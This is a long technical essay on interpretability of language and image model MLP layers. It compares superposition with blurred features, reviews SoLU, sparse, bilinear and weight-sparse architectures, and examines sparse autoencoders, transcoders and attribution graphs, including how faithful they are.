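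Like his rating of the last layer, this result is Cammarata's own judgement. He knew which result his theory predicted, and it is easy to find a shared theme in a broad set of images after seeing them. ImageNet allows a more objective test because its categories form a tree, in which kinds of car are close to each other and far from dogs. Researchers could measure the distances between the categories that activate each neuron. If small networks merge related things, these distances should be much shorter than those between random categories. Superposition should produce neurons that respond to more distant categories, especially things that seldom appear in the same photograph.

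Cammarata's retraining also supports part of Olah's idea. The redesign cleared up the messy late layers of the original InceptionV1, which Cammarata calls "an ordinary learning failure". Poor learning may well produce messy units, even if small size alone does not.

Cammarata's view of newer models conflicts with Zimmermann's human study. 雷锋网 reports that Cammarata's team could clearly interpret more than 99% of the neurons in the last layer of modern designs such as ConvNeXt. Zimmermann's workers did worst on a group of designs that included ConvNeXt. They saw units from many layers and had to predict how strongly each would respond, whereas Cammarata's team used newer tools on the last layer and decided for itself what counted as clear. The two results would be much easier to compare if Zimmermann's workers repeated their task on Cammarata's networks and Cammarata's team applied its tools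 to the units from the original study.

### What else changes with size

In comparisons across years, better tools can make neurons seem to become clearer with model size. Cammarata recalls that in a 2023 study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An automated project he started at OpenAI, also published in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. These numbers seem to follow Olah's curve, but the tools and criteria changed between studies, and the newest study examines each pole separately. Applying the 2026 tools to the old one-layer model would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

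Zimmermann and colleagues had a similar difficulty with optimised images, because engineers had developed the standard settings mainly for GoogLeNet. They adjusted the most important settings for each model, but could not revisit every choice. Their results with real photographs avoid this problem, which is one reason to trust those results more.

The comparison also depends on the people or models that judge the neurons. As neurons become more specific, judges need more knowledge to recognise what the neurons do. A rater who can't tell one terrier from another might describe a neuron for a single breed as an unreliable dog detector. Automated judges can also miss what a neuron does. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions, until his team noticed that it often fired when "boat" was about to come next. The automated judge had missed this because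 it looked only at earlier text.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one concept. The *Titanic* neuron fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so whether a rater calls it a *Titanic* neuron or a mixture may depend on whether they count weak activations. Cammarata says that the share of neurons that represent one concept depends on such choices, but that why things share a neuron matters more. That is reasonable for understanding a single network, but a comparison across sizes still needs a fixed rule, because a rule that accepts broad concepts will favour small models.

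### How to tell the accounts apart

Superposition and a lack of crisp features can both occur in the same network. A small language model might have a clear neuron for French, spread "social security" over several neurons that also respond to other things, and represent only vaguely what a particular politician did. A larger model could represent the politician more crisply but still keep short phrases in superposition. An average score for a whole model can therefore hide both effects.

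In 2024, Anthropic listed an open problem that suggests a cleaner experiment. Researchers would build a toy model in which each neuron has one known meaning, then compress it into a smaller model. Anthropic proposed studying the errors that compression introduces and how the two models' weights are related. Because the original features are known, researchers could also check what happened to each one.

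Suppose two unrelated features are each active on 1% of inputs. If the small model stores them in superposition, it can tell them apart when only one is active and should make most of its errors when both are, on about 0.01% of inputs. If it has blurred them into one concept, it cannot tell which is present on the roughly 2% of inputs where exactly one is active. Superposition should also leave two directions that researchers can read separately, whereas blurring should leave one. To distinguish an arbitrary blur from the orderly merging that Cammarata describes, researchers would need some original features that are closely related and others that are unrelated, so they could see which ones the small model combines.

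Nobody has a true list of the features in a real language model, so researchers could instead take crisp features from the largest model in a family and look for them in the smaller ones, using the same text, tools and raters for every model. In each model, they would compare the best single neuron for a feature with the best direction. If small models store the feature in superposition, the direction should be much clearer than the neuron. If small models lack the feature, both should be poor there and improve as the models grow, provided the feature lines up with a neuron once it appears.

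Testing directions with human raters would be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and there are far more directions than units. Klindt and colleagues built an automated score for image models, checked it against the human answers from the Zimmermann study, and used it to test whether other directions are more interpretable than single units. A version for text would need a comparison with random-weight networks, since a search over enough directions will find some that look meaningful by chance. Researchers would then need to ablate the highest-scoring directions to check that the model uses them.

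## Training networks so that their MLPs are easier to read

Researchers can keep a network's size and training data fixed and change only how they build or train it, as Cammarata did with InceptionV1. If one change makes the neurons readable with almost no loss in performance, it suggests one reason they were hard to read and a way to avoid the problem.

Any loss in performance matters as much as the gain in readability. Forcing each neuron to have one meaning should make a model worse if its MLP layers rely on superposition, unless it also gets more neurons, but should do little harm if mixed neurons are an accident of design. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites one study in which models performed better with fewer single-meaning neurons and another in which such neurons were associated with greater capacity, and it treats the question as unsettled.

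### Softmax Linear Units

An ordinary activation function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete. If x_i is the input to neuron i, then

SoLU(x)_i = x_i × e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + … + e^(x_n))

The fraction is a softmax, which divides a total of 1 among all the neurons and gives most of it to those with the largest inputs.

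Suppose a layer has four neurons. A feature that lies on a single neuron might give the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), which SoLU turns into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the same feature is spread evenly across the neurons, the inputs are (2, 2, 2, 2) and the outputs are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both input vectors have Euclidean length 4, but SoLU shrinks the first to about 3.8 and the second to 1. SoLU also suppresses weak activations next to strong ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). Both effects should favour features that have their own neurons.

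Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU models at five sizes, taking 60 neurons from each model. Three of the researchers spent one or two minutes on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They rated a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

| Model size | Ordinary neurons rated interpretable | SoLU neurons rated interpretable |
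|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons per model, the nine-point gap in the largest model could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the largest model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

The SoLU models let researchers make progress on early layers, where they had previously understood almost nothing. For example, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

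### How normalisation may hide features

Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. With a layer normalisation step added straight after SoLU, models of every size up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their own size.

Layer normalisation also undoes part of SoLU's effect. It subtracts the average of the activations and divides by their spread, so shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change the result.

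| Inputs | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the first list has three times the magnitude of the second, but normalisation makes their magnitudes equal. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore still have a full effect on the rest of the network when no single-neuron feature is active. The raters looked at activations before normalisation, where such a feature would be weak.

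To check for hidden features, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before. The check was informal and covered only one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples were which. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their interpretability rating because it covered only each neuron's strongest activations.

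The drop in performance and its recovery suggest that ordinary models benefit from spreading features over neurons. But normalisation can also help training by keeping activations at a convenient scale, which was the original reason for adding it. Even without SoLU, the extra normalisation made neurons easier to interpret in a 16-layer model, which scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models.

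### Allowing only eight active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* sets all but the K most active neurons in each layer to zero, so that the network can't encode features in weak activations. Its main model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer can be active at each token.

This model's neurons scored 0.866 on the automated description test, while those of an ordinary model with the same loss scored 0.605. An ordinary model as wide as the sparse one, with 8,192 neurons per layer, scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width. The ordinary model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse model needed eight times as many to match it. Across 35 small models, reducing K from 64 to 8 required layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. It is unclear whether this relationship between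 K and width holds for models that must represent more than children's stories.

The paper also used the sparse model to study how mixed neurons arise, by training a smaller, ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. About 20 neurons in the ordinary layer carried out most of each sparse neuron's role, and each of those 20 combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. One neuron in the ordinary layer mixed four unrelated functions, including predicting body parts after "own" and verbs after "they".

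This result shows that compressing a layer trained on real text can produce polysemantic neurons. But the smaller layer had to copy all the features of the larger one, whereas a network trained directly on text might learn fewer or broader features, as Cammarata's narrowed image layer did. The counts of 20 and 150 are also rough, because the paper matched neurons by whether they were active at the same time. Two sparse neurons that often fire together will seem to share neurons in the smaller layer even if their roles are separate.

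### Bilinear layers

Another approach is to leave the neurons mixed and make the layer's algebra easier. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied gated neurons without the Swish function:

a_i = (g_i · x)(r_i · x)

Each activation is now a product of two linear functions. To find how much the layer writes in some direction u, we add up the neurons' contributions:

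u · out = Σ (u · w_i)(g_i · x)(r_i · x) = xᵀQx

The matrix Q has one number for each pair of entries in the residual stream, and this number says how strongly the product of the two entries affects the output. Q can always be made symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors v_k with eigenvalues λ_k, and

xᵀQx = λ_1(v_1 · x)² + λ_2(v_2 · x)² + …

This is an exact description of what the layer writes along u, and calculating it takes only the weights.

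For a two-dimensional case, let x be 1 if the previous token is "not" and y be 1 if the current token is "bad". Suppose u is a direction that promotes positive words. The layer has two neurons, with activations x(x + y) and x(x − y). It adds the first to u and subtracts the second, so the output is 2xy. The matrix Q has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1. This gives

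2xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x − y)²

| x ("not" before) | y ("bad" here) | First neuron | Second neuron | ½(x + y)² | −½(x − y)² | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both neurons fire on "not" alone, so their activations misrepresent the layer. Q shows directly that only the combination "not bad" matters.

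Pearce and colleagues found a similar circuit in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters. One of the model's features promoted positive words after a negation. The feature's matrix had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), and their terms cancelled unless both a negation and a negative word were present. The researchers picked this example because it was clear, so it doesn't show how common such circuits are.

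The method also worked well on handwritten digits. The main eigenvectors for the digit 5 detected its top stroke and its lower part, whereas Anthropic's study of digit classifiers had found no features for parts of digits. Pearce and colleagues got the clearest eigenvectors by adding noise to the training images.

Language models are harder because researchers must first choose a meaningful output direction u. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders. In models of up to 335 million parameters, just two eigenvectors predicted most features' activations with a correlation above 0.75, counting only text on which the feature was active. But the result depended heavily on the autoencoder. In one test, training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed.

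Using bilinear layers instead of SwiGLU raises the loss only slightly. In models with about 30 million parameters, the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same amount of data and 1.336 after the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, by gradually making its Swish function linear during further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the change.

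Two newer papers extend the idea. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) uses transformers whose attention layers are also built from products, and describes their performance as comparable to that of standard transformers. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies similar algebra to language models' activations instead of changing the models' layers.

These results suggest that language models don't need a complicated activation function to perform well. However, the 2021 transformer work identified the main obstacle as the lack of meaningful neurons, not the algebra, and bilinear layers don't remove superposition. Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, so if an output depends on many overlapping features, each eigenvector may mix several of them.

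### Weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to untangle the connections between neurons by training models with most of their weights set to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and, after each training step, zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix. The matrices started dense and usually reached the target sparsity halfway through training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

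In a model whose weights are mostly zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. This discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons. It also gives the residual stream meaningful axes, which it normally lacks, because rotating the coordinates would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. They gave an on-off switch to each node, such as a neuron or an entry that a layer reads from the stream. Switching a node off fixed it at its average activation. An optimiser then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could be left on while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

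The simplest circuit they describe decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, so it detects that a string has begun. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The copied signal raises the score of a closing double mark if it is positive and of a single mark if it is negative.

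The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher could plausibly have found it without knowing the task in advance. Other circuits are more tangled. For example, the six main channels of a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested have 283 connections.

The nesting circuit did pass a demanding test. It measures depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. As predicted, the full model closed long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

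Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but a less capable model. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and a more capable model.

### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

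A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories and found that the sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. That circuit had over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

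Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on same-gender sentences, so it must have been using some other method.

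Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training itself works. Drori also switched off nodes by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues had further evidence for their circuits, including hand checks of three of them and the successful prediction about long lists.

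In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying single MLP weights. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

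On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed. In Drori's models, 9.6% passed in the sparse version and 1.5% in the dense one, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. Sparse training therefore makes single weights much easier to interpret, but most of the nonzero ones still have no short description that works. Neurons may be easier to describe, since *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports 75% accuracy for automated descriptions of neurons in OpenAI's smaller sparse model.

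### Cost, scale and links to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Some of that gap comes from current chips, which are poorly suited to scattered nonzero weights. An Nvidia H100 can do about 16 times as many operations per second on dense matrices as it can with its general-purpose circuits. The training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The estimate therefore doesn't directly measure how much ordinary models gain from superposition.

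The researchers also could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe scaling as a challenge a year later. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in mathematical proofs, but set at most 90% of those weights to zero, leaving at least about 40 million nonzero.

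Sparse training takes too much compute to use on the largest models, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. They trained both so that running some layers in one model and the rest in the other would still give the dense model's predictions.

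They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that records the type of quotation mark, then translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

These edits show that the bridges can find directions that control the dense model's behaviour. They don't show that the dense model's MLP neurons compute those directions in the same way as the sparse model's, because training the bridges rewards only matching activations and predictions. To test this, researchers could use the sparse circuit to predict unusual mistakes in the dense model, then check whether ablating the matching parts of the dense MLP removes those mistakes.

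## Replacing the MLP with a learned set of sparse features

Linking a sparse model to a dense one with bridges requires training a whole second model. Training a network to replace a single layer takes much less compute. If superposition makes the layer's neurons hard to interpret, this network could give each hidden feature its own unit, and researchers could interpret those units instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

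A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the list x of a layer's neuron activations and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

x′ = b + f_1 d_1 + … + f_m d_m

The vector e_i detects feature i, f_i is the feature's activation, and d_i is its direction, which has length 1. The constants b and c_i are also learned. Usually there are many more features than neurons. Training minimises the average of

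L = |x − x′|² + λ(f_1 + … + f_m)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, with a strength set by λ.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild the activations exactly, with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total activity of 7. The third direction alone also rebuilds them exactly, with a strength of 5. The penalty is lower for the third direction, so if this pattern is common, training will tend to give it a feature of its own. The loss doesn't distinguish between a pattern the network treats as one thing and one that is just frequent in the data.

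*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) is the best-known test of the method. It uses a simple sparse autoencoder (SAE), partly because a more powerful algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot recover from its activations. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models without superposition, in some cases allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small example shows why. Suppose one on-off neuron must help predict the next token, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D each determine a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can identify the next token when A is present, but otherwise three tokens are equally likely, for an average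 loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, two tokens are always equally likely, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss even though the features never occur together. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce language models whose neurons all have one meaning. An SAE minimises squared error instead of prediction loss, so its training doesn't favour mixing features in the same way.

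### The 2023 study of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features. Of these features, 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired less than once in a million, so the researchers left both groups out of the analysis.

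One of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The score reflected how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the tokens the unit promoted. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. For features, the rater scored each range of activation strengths separately, and the median score was 12. Weak activations fitted the explanations less well than strong ones.

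An automated test found a smaller gap between features and neurons. The language model Claude wrote a description of each unit, then used that description to judge which tokens the unit would promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study's most careful evidence concerns four features that respond to text a simple rule can recognise. The researchers also looked for matching features in a second model trained from a different random starting point.

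| Feature | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 (binary data written as letters and digits) | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The base64 figure is low mostly because the rule also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these four features because they were easy to test.

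Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fired. That share was 98% for strong activations and 25% for the weakest. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding it at its highest observed value made the model produce Arabic text. These effects are good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the SAE was trained without information about what later parts of the model did with the activations.

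No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The feature's direction had a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. The neuron that tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Superposition could explain this mixture, since two languages seldom appear at the same token, but the neuron could also be one of the broad, coherent neurons that Cammarata describes, representing foreign languages in general. The separate, causally effective Arabic direction is harder to explain without superposition.

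### Transcoders

These features describe the neurons' activations after the MLP layer's nonlinearity. The Arabic feature's activation, for example, depends on a weighted sum of 512 neuron activations, so to explain why it fired, we would have to go back through the neurons we were trying to avoid. The SAE separates the results of the layer's computation into features but doesn't explain how the layer produced those results.

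A transcoder learns the layer's whole mapping instead. If x is now the residual stream vector that enters the MLP layer and y is the layer's output, the transcoder computes

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

y′ = b + f_1 d_1 + … + f_m d_m

and training minimises |y − y′|² plus the same penalty on activity. A transcoder is therefore another MLP layer, but much wider and with few active units.

Its advantage is that features connect to each other in a simple way. If feature j in an earlier layer writes f_j d_j to the stream, it adds f_j(d_j · e_i) to the input of feature i at the same position. The number d_j · e_i depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. If it is 0.5 and feature j has an activation of 2, feature j adds 1 to the input of feature i. A path through the original neurons has no fixed number like this, because the effect of a change depends on which neurons are already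 active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used this property in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), and found transcoder features about as interpretable as those of SAEs.

If MLP layers rely on superposition, each layer simulates a larger, sparser network, and a good transcoder might recover that network. But if the neurons are already interpretable, the transcoder introduces new errors and gives researchers a second description they don't need.

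### Replacement models and attribution graphs

In 2025, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, extended transcoders to whole models with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. Several layers in a row often strengthen the same feature, which separate transcoders would show as a long chain of near-copies. A cross-layer transcoder can show it as one feature, but it may also skip steps that the model takes.

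Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model matched the original's most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. This is too inaccurate to use the replacement on its own, so the researchers corrected it separately for each prompt.

The researchers made two changes so that the transcoder model would give exactly the same output as the original on a given prompt. At every layer and token position, they added an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. They also froze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values recorded when the original model processed the prompt. The input to every feature is then an exact sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows.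 The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it. They could typically remove about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

Suppose an MLP layer writes 10 along some direction and the transcoder accounts for 8. The error term supplies the other 2. If a later feature reads this direction with a weight of 0.5, the graph shows it receiving 4 from named features and 1 from the error term, but doesn't explain where that 1 came from. Because attention is frozen, the graph can show that information about an earlier word reached the current position, but not why an attention head attended to that word.

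The corrections guarantee that the output is right, so a correct output is not evidence that the graph is right. The researchers therefore tested graphs by editing features in the original model, letting the later layers respond, and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They found that features for words that might end the second line of a rhyming couplet were active before the model began writing that line. In 25 poems, they suppressed the features for the planned word and added those for a word from another poem. The model ended the line with the new word in 70% of the poems.

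That result is probably not an artifact of the transcoder, since the edit was made to the original model. It shows that these features control the rhyme, but not that the graph includes everything else involved. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the replacement model's response to an edit drifted further from the original model's over successive layers. The team got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases, including a circuit for adding two numbers, come from that quarter.

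### Reconstruction error measured in training compute

The 4,096-feature SAE recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to reducing the loss, and the largest SAE recovered 94.5%. However, Bricken and colleagues warn that each further gain may take more features than the last.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed a much harsher measure, the training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as a model with an SAE inserted. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single point in the residual stream usually raised a language model's loss to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit takes SAEs at several layers, which could raise the loss further.

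The two measures can give very different results for the same SAE. Suppose a model's loss is 0.5 above the lowest possible value, and the SAE raises it by another 0.25. If ablating the layer would have raised the loss by 5, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. Now suppose the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value shrinks in proportion to compute to the power −0.15, which is close to what DeepMind's Chinchilla study of language model training found. A gap of 0.75 instead of 0.5 then corresponds to about one-fifteenth of the compute, a reduction of 93%.

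The people who replied to Bushnaq mostly accepted his point. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, agreed that comparing the loss with that of a model whose layer is fully ablated produces misleadingly large percentages. He added that a good SAE also needs features people can explain. Neel Nanda agreed too, but said that it is usually hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute, and that nobody knew how to judge the quality of an SAE.

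The features an SAE finds can be correct even when there is a large loss of compute, but such a loss means the SAE hasn't accounted for the whole layer. As Bushnaq points out, an SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90% of them, and still raise the model's loss by only a small fraction of a unit. The missing features may include the rare and specialised knowledge that makes large models more capable than small ones.

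### Feature splitting and exceptions

Dictionaries for language models, like those for digit classifiers, don't give a definite list of features. Larger dictionaries keep dividing features into narrower ones, so the number of features found in an MLP layer depends on the dictionary. One dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing.

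Bricken and colleagues think splitting reflects how features are arranged. If the directions for "the" in algebra and "the" in geometry lie close together, a small dictionary can cover both with one feature, while a large one separates them. Both descriptions can be accurate at their own level of detail, just as "dog" and "terrier" can both correctly describe the same animal.

A broad feature with arbitrary exceptions is harder to defend. The Arabic feature failed to fire on several examples of the prefix "al-" ("the") because another Arabic feature fired instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) studied such gaps in features for a word's first letter. A feature for words beginning with S might fire on most of them but not on "short".

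The activity penalty encourages these gaps. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activations contain one unit of each. Using both features takes a total activation of 2, while a single feature that points halfway between them needs only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that has absorbed the first-letter information. The model may represent the first letter of "short" as it does for any other word, even though the dictionary represents it differently. An intervention on the "begins with S" feature would miss words like "short", and a circuit diagram would contain exceptions that don't exist in the model.

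### Features in random networks

Text has structure of its own, so an SAE may find interpretable features that have nothing to do with what a model has learned. The cleanest test is to train SAEs on a network with random weights, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues did with Pythia-architecture models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). Automated descriptions of the features scored about as well for random models as for trained ones.

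This can happen because a random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can easily learn a feature for that token, and a language model can easily describe it. A good description score therefore does not establish that training produced the feature.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar test by shuffling the entries in each of their model's weight matrices. The SAE trained on the shuffled model found many features for single tokens, such as "file" or a full stop. Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not explain them well. They concluded that training had given the real model's activations a richer structure than the data alone would produce. Heap and colleagues also found signs that features in trained models were more abstract, a difference that automated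 description scores did not reflect.

Random networks also cannot explain the effects of interventions. Bricken and colleagues observed that ablating an Arabic feature damaged the model's ability to predict Arabic, an ability that a randomly weighted model does not have. The control is mainly a problem for studies that rely on description scores alone.

### When a substitute computes something else

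Cammarata objects that researchers who train a second model usually end up ignoring the original. This risk is greatest for transcoders, which are meant to explain how a layer computes its output but are trained only to produce similar outputs while keeping feature activity low.

Anthropic demonstrated the problem in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) with a small network that computes the absolute value of each input. When one input pattern appeared often enough in the training data, the transcoder memorised the answer for that pattern instead of computing the absolute values.

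The arithmetic is the same as for absorbed features. Suppose the network has three inputs, and the pattern (1, 1, 1) is very common. A faithful transcoder activates one feature for each input, with a total sparsity penalty of 3. A single feature that activates on the whole pattern and writes (1, 1, 1) has a penalty of only √3, or about 1.73. Both give the same output on the common pattern. But if the inputs change to (1.3, 1, 0.7), the real layer outputs (1.3, 1, 0.7), while the single feature may still write (1, 1, 1). Anthropic recovered the right solution in this toy case by also training the transcoder to match how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

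In a language model, a transcoder might similarly learn one feature for a common phrase that the real layer handles one word at a time. The feature would have a clear description, and adding it to the model might even have the expected effect. Researchers could catch the mistake by changing one word of the phrase and comparing how the outputs of the layer and the transcoder change.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how learned substitutes respond to changed inputs in five families of language models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They changed sentences in three ways, from replacing one word with a synonym to having a language model rephrase the sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after each change, dividing the number of features the two lists shared by the number of distinct features across both. A score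 of 1 means the lists contain the same features.

| Substitute | One synonym | Rephrased sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |

These scores are averages over layers. A score of 0.31 means that the two lists of 20 features have only nine or ten in common. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture". After a small change in wording, the main features concern workplace culture instead, so an auditor who relied on them would miss the danger.

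The features may change because the models' behavior changes, so the changes do not by themselves show that the substitutes are unfaithful. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time. Measuring how much the most active MLP neurons change on the same sentences would help. If they are just as unstable, the transcoder's features may accurately reflect instability in the model.

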